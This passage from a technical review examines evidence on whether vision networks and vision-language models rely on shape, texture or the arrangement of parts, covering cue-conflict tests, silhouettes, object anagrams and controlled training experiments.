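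The title *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* is stronger than the evidence supports. Smoothing lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%, so this network relies on texture much more than people do. The results fit better with Burgert and colleagues' narrower claim that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias.

The comparison between cues is also uneven, because fine shuffling removed much more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture, at least by the team's measurements on 800 ImageNet photographs. Smoothing left about half of the fine detail (55% of the local variation in brightness and 49% of the energy in fine patterns), while fine shuffling reduced the score for preserved edges to 18% of the original. The edge score exaggerates the damage, because it compares edges at the same positions and a shuffled square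 keeps the contours inside it. Still, the accuracies of 80% and 28% aren't enough to determine how much the network would rely on each cue if both were equally weak.

The choice of photographs probably also made texture seem less important. Burgert and colleagues selected the pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and added others by hand for the few categories that had too few. Such pictures are likely to show an object clearly, with several cues that indicate the same category, so the network can still classify them when one cue is removed.

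Their analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes supports this suspicion. Relative accuracy after smoothing averaged 62%, compared with 80% on the selected pictures. Part of the difference must come from the finer labels, since telling two breeds of dog apart may require details of the fur that aren't needed to recognise a dog. Relative accuracy after fine shuffling was lower still, averaging 24%, and shuffling did more harm than smoothing in 88% of classes. Zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. Shuffling therefore hurts more than smoothing across the full set of classes as well as on the selected pictures, although results on the selected pictures understate how much smoothing hurts.

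Much of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture crowded with bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours of each bottle as local shape. A network that responds to the neck of a bottle wherever it appears is therefore biased towards texture by the first definition and relies on local shape by the second. Both teams agree that the standard networks can classify many pictures without using an object's overall outline, and the standard ResNet-50's 83% after coarse shuffling supports this.

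Researchers still disagree about whether classifiers rely more on small contours or fine surface patterns. Burgert and colleagues' results suggest that contours matter more in most ordinary photographs, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Their account doesn't easily explain why networks classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. But a network could rely mainly on local shape in photographs and still classify by skin texture when the two cues conflict, so neither study's measurements contradict the other's.

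### Pictures with a single cue

Kim and colleagues show networks pictures that contain only one cue. Their test, REFINED-BIAS, has 20 categories with 300 pictures each. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and brain coral.

To make a shape picture, the team used a program to find the object in a photograph, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours, including those inside the object as well as its outline, in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches of four different sizes from the object's interior and rearranged them so that neither the outline nor a visible grid remained. They then removed unclear pictures by hand, but repeating the main analysis without this step gave similar results.

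Sixty-six people correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures in the new pictures. In a parallel test with cue-conflict pictures, 22 people correctly named 78% of the shapes and only 42% of the textures. The new pictures are therefore much clearer to people, and their shapes and textures are closer to each other in difficulty.

The score takes into account where the right label comes in a network's full ranking. If r(i) is the rank of the right label for picture *i* and there are N pictures, then

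sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r(i).

Suppose a network ranks the right label first for an hourglass, second for a clock and fourth for an iPod. Its shape sensitivity for these pictures is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58, although its first choice is right only once. A label in 100th place would add almost nothing. The team calculates shape and texture sensitivity separately, then divides shape sensitivity by the sum of the two to get shape preference. The separate scores keep information that the shape-bias ratio loses.

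The table gives the scores for some of the networks, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy for comparison.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 46% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 64% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 78% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B | 79% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
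| Swin-B | 83% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | 85% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The BagNet with 9-pixel squares scores close to zero on shape and high on texture, as expected if the shape pictures require more than tiny details. The one with 33-pixel squares reaches 0.24 on shape, so some of the score can come from local contours. This fits the team's definition of shape, which includes local structure, but it means that a high score does not measure global shape alone.

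ResNet-50 recognises the two kinds of single-cue picture about equally well, although it mostly follows texture on cue-conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues take the similar accuracy as agreement with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the network doesn't strongly rely on texture. But single-cue pictures measure how well the network can use each cue, not which one it follows when both are present. A network may recognise an hourglass from its contours and a strawberry from its surface, and still follow the surface when the two cues disagree.

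The results also conflict with those from the earlier outlines. VGG-19's first choice was wrong for all 40 of Baker and colleagues' outlines, but its shape sensitivity here is 0.61. This could be because Kim and colleagues kept contours inside the object, derived them from photographs, and chose categories with especially distinctive shapes. VGG-19 evidently had more usable information about shape than the earlier results suggested, though the new test doesn't show how much of that information was about global shape.

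### Transformers and the link with accuracy

Among the transformers, Swin and CMT were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT. Unlike ViT, Swin first compares patches within small windows, and CMT adds convolutional filters. Kim and colleagues suggest that combining local features before relating distant ones helps a network recognise shape. This is plausible, but they tested only two sizes of each model, and Swin and CMT are also more accurate overall. The team avoids direct comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks because the transformers were trained on mixed and altered photographs, and this training alone could raise their scores.

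To examine the effect of training separately, the team compared 32 versions of ResNet-50. Both shape and texture sensitivity tended to rise with ImageNet accuracy. The baseline had a shape sensitivity of 0.56, a texture sensitivity of 0.57 and an accuracy of 76%. A version trained on mixed photographs scored higher on all three, with 0.83, 0.67 and 80%. A version trained on both ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet had higher shape sensitivity than the baseline (0.73) but lower texture sensitivity (0.51) and accuracy (75%). Greater shape sensitivity therefore did not guarantee better accuracy if texture sensitivity fell.

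When Kim and colleagues compared different convolutional architectures, the more accurate ones were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. They attribute this to the size of the area of a picture that can influence one unit near the top of the network. This size had a rank correlation of 0.94 with shape sensitivity, and networks with smaller areas tended to be more sensitive to texture. The advantage of using both cues therefore appeared when only the training varied, not across all types of network.

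These correlations don't show that better use of shape or texture causes better accuracy. Any improvement that helps a network recognise ordinary strawberries may also help it recognise a patch of strawberry skin. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so comparing them partly means comparing different objects. A particular network might recognise hourglasses more easily than strawberries for reasons unrelated to any general preference for shape.

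Kim and colleagues support their test, REFINED-BIAS, by showing that it detects a shift towards shape in four groups of networks whose training should encourage it. They report that neither Tartaglini and colleagues' test nor Burgert and colleagues' showed this shift consistently. They assume that the training had the expected effect, which is part of what the test should measure. The result also depends on the categories chosen. With less distinctive ones, the shift was not statistically significant in any of the four groups. REFINED-BIAS may therefore measure recognition well for categories where a cue is especially informative, but its results do not necessarily hold for cats or cars.

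### Silhouettes and vision-language models

*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models, 19 openly available and seven proprietary, on silhouettes, which remove everything inside an object's outline. It compared the results with those for the full-colour pictures in six collections. The table gives average accuracies for 16 of the open models.

| Collection | Labels | Full picture | Silhouette |
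|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, objects and animals | 100 | 41.4% | 6.2% |
| DIS5K, objects with intricate edges | 125 | 39.8% | 26.3% |
| ThinObject5K, thin objects | 193 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| PASCAL VOC, common objects | 20 | 64.2% | 44.9% |
| CUB-200, bird species | 200 | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Pokémon | 1,160 | 4.8% | 1.2% |

Baranwal and colleagues call the losses a universal collapse caused by a reliance on texture. Thin objects are a clear exception, probably because a wire or comb has little surface to lose. The bird results also don't show a fault specific to the models, because many species have nearly the same outline and the team did not test whether people could tell them apart.

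The scoring also made the task harder, because a model had to produce the exact label in its own words, so "dog" would be wrong if the label was "beagle". The same rule applied to the full pictures, so it can't explain the whole drop, but someone who sees only an outline has more reason to give a general answer. The silhouettes were white on black and at most 200 pixels long. VGG-19 had recognised far fewer white silhouettes than black ones, and Baranwal and colleagues did not test whether newer models have the same weakness.

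The proprietary models differed widely on the Pokémon, which the team took from small game pictures. GPT-4.1 fell from 79% with the full picture to 49% with the silhouette, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65% to 53%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 27%. Haiku's result is hard to reconcile with a universal collapse. The test can't separate architecture from training data and other differences, so it doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the cause must be architectural. The team based that conclusion on the poor results of open models with 1 to 26 billion weights, but the proprietary models did much better. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

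### Familiarity with the objects

Part of the variation in the Pokémon results comes from how well known the characters are. They were released in eight groups, called generations, and the earliest are the most familiar. GPT-4.1 named 58% of the silhouettes from the first generation and 39% from the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 29% and 15%. The study's figures by generation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't fit the model's overall score, so they are of little use here.

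Wrong answers show the same tendency. When the open models named the wrong Pokémon, 79% of those names came from the first generation, which makes up only 20% of the collection. Baranwal and colleagues argue that models fall back on common names from their training when they can't identify a silhouette. They report that the generations are similar in complexity, so the later outlines are probably not just harder. They also say dedicated fans recognise about 70% of first-generation silhouettes and very few later ones, but they describe no experiment behind these figures.

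Familiarity can't explain the whole loss from removing colour and surface detail, because even for the first generation, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 85% with the full picture to 58% with the silhouette. Its accuracy with the full picture was lower for the eighth generation, at 71%, so part of the difference between generations has nothing to do with silhouettes. However, with silhouettes it kept about two-thirds of its full-picture accuracy for the first generation and only a little over half for the eighth, so an object may need to be very familiar for a model to name it from the outline alone.

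A high score on these pictures can also overstate what a model has learned about shape. Pokémon usually appear in a few standard poses, and guessing them from their silhouettes is a familiar game, so the training data may include the test outlines with their names. Matching an outline from the training data is easier than recognising a cat's silhouette in a pose the model has never seen.

Models do much better when the categories are familiar and few. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people whose answers Geirhos and colleagues had collected. The vision-language models that answered in words chose from a list. For models without text output, the team classified the responses by comparing them with labelled examples. People had no such examples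 and saw each picture only briefly, so the comparison favours the models, but it still shows that current models do not generally fail on silhouettes.

Athreya and Malladi also checked whether models and people made mistakes on the same pictures. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong, and the expected value depends only on how accurate each is. Of the 34 models that beat people, only four agreed with them as closely as people agreed with one another. All four were proprietary, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and text like CLIP, was more accurate than people but shared few of their mistakes, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and came close to the human level of agreement.

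Many of these models make different mistakes from people, which suggests that they use the outline differently, although κ doesn't show how. They may rely on separate parts of the contour. A filled silhouette of a cat still has two pointed ears and a thin tail, and a model could name the cat from these without using their positions on the body.

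## Pictures made of the same pieces in a different arrangement

Researchers test whether networks use the positions of an object's parts by keeping the pieces of a picture and changing only how they fit together. A network that ignores these positions should classify a cat's silhouette just as easily with the tail attached to the head.

### Animals with one half flipped

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A left-facing wolf then has its head above its hind legs but keeps nearly all of its contour. They called these pictures Frankensteins. According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, a trade-press summary, the pictures confused people but not convolutional networks. This agrees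 with the 2018 experiment in which Baker and colleagues disrupted an object's overall shape and networks still gave the same labels.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that flipping has no effect on a symmetric shape. A turtle seen from above has nearly the same outline on both sides, so its Frankenstein still looks like an ordinary turtle. A network that names it correctly may be using the arrangement of its parts. Such pictures make networks seem less sensitive to arrangement than they are, though they can't explain why people did worse on the same set.

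A more serious problem is that the network has no better label to choose. A wolf's Frankenstein is made entirely of wolf parts, so "wolf" is still the best label on the list. The network may have information about the misplaced legs but no label that expresses it.

### Arrangement in sketches, photographs and faces

Convolutional networks can learn to use arrangement, at least when they need it. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, showed this by scrambling information inside the network, because cutting up the picture also damages the parts and adds false edges. They first trained networks whose units each respond only to a small square of the picture, 11 or 23 pixels wide in the smallest versions. They then fixed the weights and used the output to train a second network that could combine information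 from the whole picture.

Adding the second network raised accuracy on hand-drawn sketches a great deal, but much less when it received the first network's output in scrambled order. On animal photographs and ImageNet, the gain was small and disappeared after scrambling. When the team scrambled the output only during testing, accuracy fell sharply for sketches but only a little for animal photographs. Sketches have no fur, so a network must rely more on the positions of the lines to classify them.

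Face recognition also seems to depend on how the parts are arranged. Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested two networks trained to identify people. They changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and mouth in some pictures, and replaced the eyes or mouth with another person's in others. The changes in spacing altered the networks' representations more than the replacements did. All faces have the same parts in the same order, so spacing is one of the few things that can distinguish them. A wolf and an elephant differ in many other ways, so a network trained on ordinary photographs may be able to tell them apart without learning how their parts fit together.

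### Two animals from sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues removed those other differences by making pairs of pictures they called object anagrams. Both pictures in a pair use the same 16 square pieces, which show, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Unlike a Frankenstein, the rearranged picture has a new correct answer.

The method comes from Geng, Park and Owens (2024) and uses a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. To make an anagram, the program estimates the noise twice per step. It makes one estimate for the picture as it stands, with a description of a wolf. Then it puts the pieces into the second order and makes another estimate with a description of an elephant. Finally, it moves the second estimate back into the first order and adds the two:

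ε = ε(wolf) + P⁻¹(ε(elephant)),

where P puts the pieces into the elephant order and P⁻¹ undoes this. Each step therefore makes the picture a little more like a wolf in one order and a little more like an elephant in the other. (The published formula uses the first description for both estimates. This must be a misprint, because nothing would then produce the elephant.)

Every description specified a painting with "simple black paint texture on a grey background", so colour and surface give little indication of which animal is shown. The nine categories are bears, bunnies, cats, elephants, frogs, lizards, tigers, turtles and wolves. The test has 144 pictures in 72 pairs, and 72 is also the number of ordered combinations of two different animals from the nine.

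### Why both answers must be right

The team's measure, the configural shape score, is

score = pairs with both pictures named correctly / all pairs.

A program that guesses at random among nine categories has a 1/9 chance of getting each picture right, and a 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 chance (about 1.2%) of getting both pictures in a pair right.

A classifier whose answer depends only on which pieces a picture contains, and not on their arrangement, must give the same answer for the wolf and the elephant. The correct answers differ, so at most one of its two answers can be right, and it fails the pair. It fails every other pair for the same reason, so its score is zero, even if it names one picture in each pair correctly and gets half of all the pictures right. Such a classifier would be far above random guessing on ordinary accuracy, but slightly below it on the configural shape score.

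A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a network's score is *s*, its accuracy on single pictures can be anything from *s*, when it gets both pictures wrong in every failed pair, to (1 + *s*)/2, when it gets one right in each. A network that scores 24% could therefore classify anywhere from 24% to 62% of single pictures correctly. If its accuracy is only 24%, it may simply be bad at recognising painted animals. Doshi and colleagues say that even models with poor scores can classify single anagram pictures successfully, so the main difficulty is arrangement. Reporting each model's single-picture accuracy beside its score would show how far this holds.

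The pieces are also not quite identical when they reach a network. The team crops the 256-pixel-wide pictures to the central 224 pixels, which removes 16 pixels from each side. A piece at the edge of the wolf picture therefore loses a strip that it keeps in the middle of the elephant picture. The team also mentions rotating the pieces in one passage, although the method they describe only reorders them. A network could in principle use these small differences, so a score just above zero does not prove that it uses arrangement.

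### The scores of 86 models

The table shows six of the 86 trained models. The numbers of pairs are calculated from the scores.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs named correctly (of 72) | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 41% | 2 | 3% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 55% | 1 | 1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 61% | 4 | 6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76% | 17 | 24% |
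| DINOv2-B/14 | 84% | 44 | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75% | 56 | 78% |

The most instructive comparison is between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP, two vision transformers of the same size with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. SigLIP, which was trained on pictures with text, correctly names more than three times as many pairs. A model can therefore reach about 75% on ImageNet without making much use of arrangement, and letting patches exchange information is not enough to make a transformer use arrangement. ResNet-50 scored 17%. The highest scores came from SigLIP, EVA-CLIP (also trained with text) and the DINOv2 models, which were trained on pictures without labels.

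Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores to training that links parts of a picture to the whole. In DINOv2, one network receives a small section of a picture and learns to match the output of another network that receives a larger section. Captions may have a similar effect, since they describe the whole picture while the network often receives only a section. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of this training from other differences. SigLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different, far larger collections than ImageNet, and those collections may contain more paintings. The team also obtained the answers differently. SigLIP compared each picture with written category names, while ViT-B/16 scored ImageNet's labels, and the team used the highest-scoring label for each category.

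How a transformer receives information about position also matters. Without this information, it treats its patches as an unordered collection, much like the blind classifier above. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position in the picture. Doshi and colleagues tested five versions that encode how far apart two patches are, either instead of using these codes or in addition to them. These versions scored between 39% and 53%, compared with 24% for the standard one. All were trained on labels, so a network can reach a moderate score without captions or DINOv2's method. If the versions were otherwise trained alike, which the paper does not state, changing the position code alone can double the score.

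People also took the test. They saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for 500 milliseconds, and then chose one of nine icons. The paper shows the human score as a line on a graph but doesn't give the number. The team writes that the best models approach this line, so the human score must be above SigLIP's 78%.

With only 72 pairs, each pair accounts for 1.4 percentage points of a model's score. The team therefore made a set of 1,440 pairs and retested all 86 models. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, so the ranking does not depend on which pictures were chosen.

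### Comparison with shape bias

The configural shape score correlates at 0.64 with shape bias on cue-conflict pictures, so each score accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training that raises shape bias, such as training on Stylized ImageNet, barely changed the configural shape score.

The shape bias in this comparison is a corrected version that Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network*, had proposed:

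corrected shape bias = √(shape bias × share of all pictures named by shape).

The correction lowers the score of models that output the shape's category for only a few pictures. An untrained AlexNet did so for 5.75% of pictures, about what guessing among 16 categories would give, yet its ordinary shape bias was 47%. Its corrected value is √(0.466 × 0.0575), or 0.16. But the same formula would give about 0.17 for the trained ResNet-50 that Wolff and Wolff tested, so it barely separates that network from the untrained one.

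The configural shape score also predicts other results better than shape bias does. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures is 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For a test of whether models use the object rather than the background, the correlations are 0.76 and 0.32. Many of the top scorers were trained on very large datasets, which could improve both their configural shape scores and their robustness, so these correlations don't show that using arrangement makes a network more robust.

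### Clues where the pieces meet

Moving the pieces creates new contours along their borders. Two pieces that meet in the wolf may form the tip of an ear that is absent from the elephant. A network could name both animals from such details without relating distant parts of the picture. Doshi and colleagues call this "border hacking" and test for it with the BagNets, because many of the small squares a BagNet uses lie across a border.

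The BagNets named between one and four of the 72 pairs, where guessing would give about one. Details up to 33 pixels across are therefore not enough, at least for networks of this kind. (The team's ImageNet accuracies for them are a few points lower than those that Kim and colleagues report.)

A network could still rely on details larger than a single piece. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a two-by-two block of pieces is 128 pixels wide and could hold a whole head. A network that recognised heads of this size could name both the wolf and the elephant from the head alone. It would use the arrangement of neighbouring pieces, but not the global shape of the animal. Farahat and colleagues built convolutional networks whose units cover areas 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, and testing such networks on the anagrams would show how large an area a high score requires.

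### Blocking the exchange between distant patches

Transformers allow a more direct test, because their patches exchange information only in a series of steps called attention blocks. Researchers can prevent the exchange over certain distances and measure the effect on the score. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which cuts a picture into 256 patches. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, much smaller than a puzzle piece.

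The experiment restricted one attention block at a time so that each patch received information either only from patches at most one or two steps away or only from patches further away. The class token, a separate list of numbers that gathers information for the final answer, could always receive information from every patch.

DINOv2's score fell sharply when patches in a middle block of the network could use only their close neighbours, and much less when the restriction applied to an early or late block. The score hardly changed when patches could use only distant patches. Restricting patches to their neighbours made less difference in the supervised ViT-B/16, which scores 24%. Doshi and colleagues suggest that early blocks process small areas, middle blocks reinterpret those areas using the rest of the picture, and late blocks gather the results.

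Another experiment removed the exchange between distant patches from all the blocks before a given point, or from all the blocks after it. In four sizes of DINOv2, the largest changes to the final class token again came from the middle blocks. This makes it unlikely that later blocks make up for what the middle ones lose.

The contrast between near and distant patches may partly reflect how much information each condition removes. Only 13 patches, including the patch itself, lie within two steps of a given patch, counting steps horizontally and vertically. The condition that blocks distant patches blocks 243 of the 256, while the one that blocks near patches blocks 13. A fairer comparison would leave each patch with access to 13 randomly chosen distant patches. The comparison between early, middle and late blocks doesn't have this problem, because the same number of patches is blocked in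 each.

"Distant" patches may be only three steps (42 pixels) apart, so they can belong to the same puzzle piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 depends on information from beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, but it doesn't show that the model relates a head to a tail.

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, adds that high-scoring models preserve information about position into their deeper layers, while the information about content at each position changes with its surroundings. A network needs both properties to recognise a dark curve as a trunk from its position.

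### Two wolves from different pieces

A correct answer shows that a network can tell the wolf from the elephant, but not how it represents them. To examine these representations, Doshi and colleagues compared three kinds of picture pairs, 60 of each: different animals made of the same pieces, different animals made of different pieces, and the same animal made of different pieces.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, which scores 78%, pictures made of the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle, pictures of two wolves made of different pieces began to become more similar, and in the later layers they were more similar than pictures of a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. By the end, sharing pieces made no difference to similarity. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces remained the most similar through the last layer.

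The pattern held across the other models. The configural shape score correlated at 0.80 with how much more similar the last layer's representations were for pictures of the same animal, and at −0.70 with the influence of shared pieces. Doshi and colleagues call this greater similarity "category influence", but two wolves made from different pieces also have similar outlines. The anagrams separate arrangement from local pieces, but arrangement and category remain as closely linked as in ordinary photographs.

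The DINOv2 models learned without labels, yet within this group of eight models the correlation with "category influence" was even higher, at 0.94. They may have formed categories on their own, or they may represent wolf-shaped things as similar because of their shape. The anagrams can't be used to tell which, because none of them shows a wolf in an unusual pose or a wolf-shaped object that isn't a wolf.

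All nine categories are also animals, and one diffusion model generated all the pictures in one style. The model's biases may limit which arrangements occur. Arrangement also matters for chairs and bicycles, but a network that scores well on animals may not use arrangement to recognise those objects.

### The same picture as an animal and an object

Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used anagrams to study animacy. They turned the whole picture by 90 or 180 degrees instead of rearranging its pieces. Each of their six pictures shows an animal one way round and an object the other: dog and boot, duck and airplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and pair of shoes, horse and boat. The dog and the boot consist of the same pixels, so they have the same colours and surface, and their outlines differ only in orientation.

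All eight experiments tested people, and none tested a network. In two of them, people looked at five pictures and, after a three-second pause, had to find the one that had changed. They were 3.7 and 4.7 percentage points more accurate when an animal became an object, or an object became an animal, than when the change stayed within one category. So a rabbit that became a boot was easier to notice than one that became a dog, even though the boot and the dog were the same picture.

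In other experiments, people searched for a picture they had just seen. They found an animal 108 milliseconds faster among objects than among other animals, and an object 124 milliseconds faster among animals than among other objects. When they only had to say whether the picture was present, these advantages were 94 and 79 milliseconds.

Turning a picture still changes its orientation, so Boger and Firestone repeated the search with 145 people, using blank shapes. Each shape had the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the original picture. This kept the picture's proportions and orientation but made it unrecognisable. The advantage fell to 2 milliseconds, compared with 76 for the anagrams. Written words such as "dog" and "boot" gave no advantage either, so the effect depends on seeing the pictures, not just on thinking of their names.

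The blank shapes rule out overall orientation as the cause, but they lack the gaps between an animal's legs and every contour inside the body, so the direction of these smaller features could still help people tell the two groups apart. Boger and Firestone acknowledge that people may instead be responding to the difference between natural and manufactured things, since all their animals are natural and all their objects are manufactured.

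The same pictures could test whether a network groups things by kind. A researcher could check whether a layer represents the dog as more similar to the sheep than to the car, which is the sheep picture rotated. Colour and texture can't produce such a difference, because the sheep and the car share them exactly. The six pictures allow 15 comparisons between two animals and 30 between an animal and an object from a different picture. For networks, rotating the pictures by 180 degrees would be better than rotating them by 90, because it keeps horizontal edges horizontal and vertical edges vertical, and the filters in early layers respond strongly to edge direction.

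Such a test would still have to control for shape. A dog, a sheep and a horse all have a head at one end and legs below, so a layer could group them by body plan alone. New anagrams would need animals with very different shapes, such as a snake and a turtle. Boger and Firestone suggest using rocks and trees for the other half, since these are natural but not alive in the way animals are. If a layer grouped the snake with the turtle and separated both from a rock and a tree made of the same pieces, the result would be hard to explain by texture, a shared body plan or the difference between natural and manufactured things.

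## Networks trained on controlled data

The tests described so far use already trained networks, so they can show that a network relies more on fur than on outlines, but not why. The architecture might make shape hard to learn, the training photographs might make fur an easy way to predict the right label, or the training goal might favour the use of fur. Researchers can separate these causes by training networks that differ in only one of them, much as Duyck and colleagues changed how AlexNet grouped animal-shaped objects by changing the labels. Such experiments also show whether a network that ignores shape could have learned to use it.

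### Learning shape from pictures with conflicting cues

In the first experiments for their 2020 conference paper *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. A network with a built-in preference for texture should need more pictures or more time to learn the shape labels than the texture labels.

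The clearest results come from Navon letters, large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Both come from the same alphabet and differ only in size, so neither is harder to recognise in principle. The team also used the cue-conflict pictures, as well as photographs with added noise or fog, but in those the shape may be easier or harder to make out than the texture.

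Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer pictures and in less time. A convolutional network can therefore learn global shape when the labels require it. The experiment doesn't show what a network will learn when shape and texture both lead to the right label, as they do in ordinary photographs.

### Cropping, colour changes and noise

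In standard ImageNet training, the network receives a random section of each photograph, covering from 8% to 100% of its area. A small section of a cat photograph may contain plenty of fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. Both networks became about six percentage points less accurate on ImageNet.

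The team then altered the training photographs in other ways. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50 of adding these changes one after another. The "shape" and "texture" columns give the share of all cue-conflict pictures for which the network's answer matched that cue, and the last column gives its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape | Texture | ImageNet | Sketches |
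|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + altered colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + sections of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent changes | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

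The last network gave the shape answer more than three times as often as the first, so its higher shape bias did not come only from giving fewer texture answers. But it was also 5.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, where texture often helps. A network that has become better at recognising shape should also do better on sketches. Sketch accuracy improved at first but stayed flat over the last three rows, even though shape bias rose by another 13.5 points.

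### Training goals and architectures

ImageNet's labels might bias networks towards texture, since telling apart dozens of similarly shaped dog breeds requires information about their coats. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that need no labels. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to predict ImageNet classes.

In one task, the network had to tell whether a photograph was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%, mainly because the network gave fewer texture answers. It named the shape in 14.2% of pictures, up from 13.5%. Another method, SimCLR, trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same photograph similarly. It gave a shape bias of 37.0%, but a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more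 than the task.

Changes to the architecture also had little effect. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and a version that replaced convolution with attention between nearby positions had a shape bias of 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. The one that best matched brain and behavioural data scored only 20.3%.

Across 16 networks trained in the same way, shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.66), whereas in the table above accuracy fell as shape bias rose. The two results are compatible. More accurate architectures named the shape more often without naming the texture significantly less often, so they may extract more information of both kinds. By contrast, blur, noise and altered colours make texture less reliable during training, so the network loses some texture information that would have helped it classify ordinary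 photographs.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter most. Their evidence supports this for the convolutional networks and training tasks of 2020, but they did not test vision transformers or models trained with text.

### Information that a network encodes but does not use

A network *encodes* an object's shape if a researcher can work out the shape from the network's activations, and *uses* the shape if that information affects the network's answers. Baker and colleagues' latency problem arises when a network encodes shape without using it.

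Hermann and colleagues measured the shape and texture information encoded in an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, both trained on the centres of ImageNet photographs. They fixed the networks' weights, then trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict pictures from the activations in one layer. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be correct 6.25% of the time.

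The decoder correctly identified the shape in 77.9% of pictures and the texture in 65.6% from AlexNet's convolutional layers. It identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9% from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. The networks' own classifications matched the shape in only 19.3% of pictures for AlexNet and 16.3% for ResNet-50, so both networks encoded far more information about shape than they used.

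Decoding accuracy for shape fell in later layers. In ResNet-50, it fell at the step that averages each filter's response over the whole picture, which discards the position of each response. Some information about shape is therefore lost just before the network chooses a label. However, the decoder may have relied on local contours, so its success doesn't show that the networks encoded the arrangement of an animal's parts.

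Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate codes for what they call content and style. Content includes an object's identity, its shape and the layout of the scene. Style includes texture, colours and artistic rendering. The team multiplied a network's list of activations *h* by a matrix *Q*,

z = Qh,

and divided the new list *z* into a content part, a style part and a remainder. They trained *Q* so that one scene rendered in two styles had similar content parts, and two scenes rendered in one style had similar style parts.

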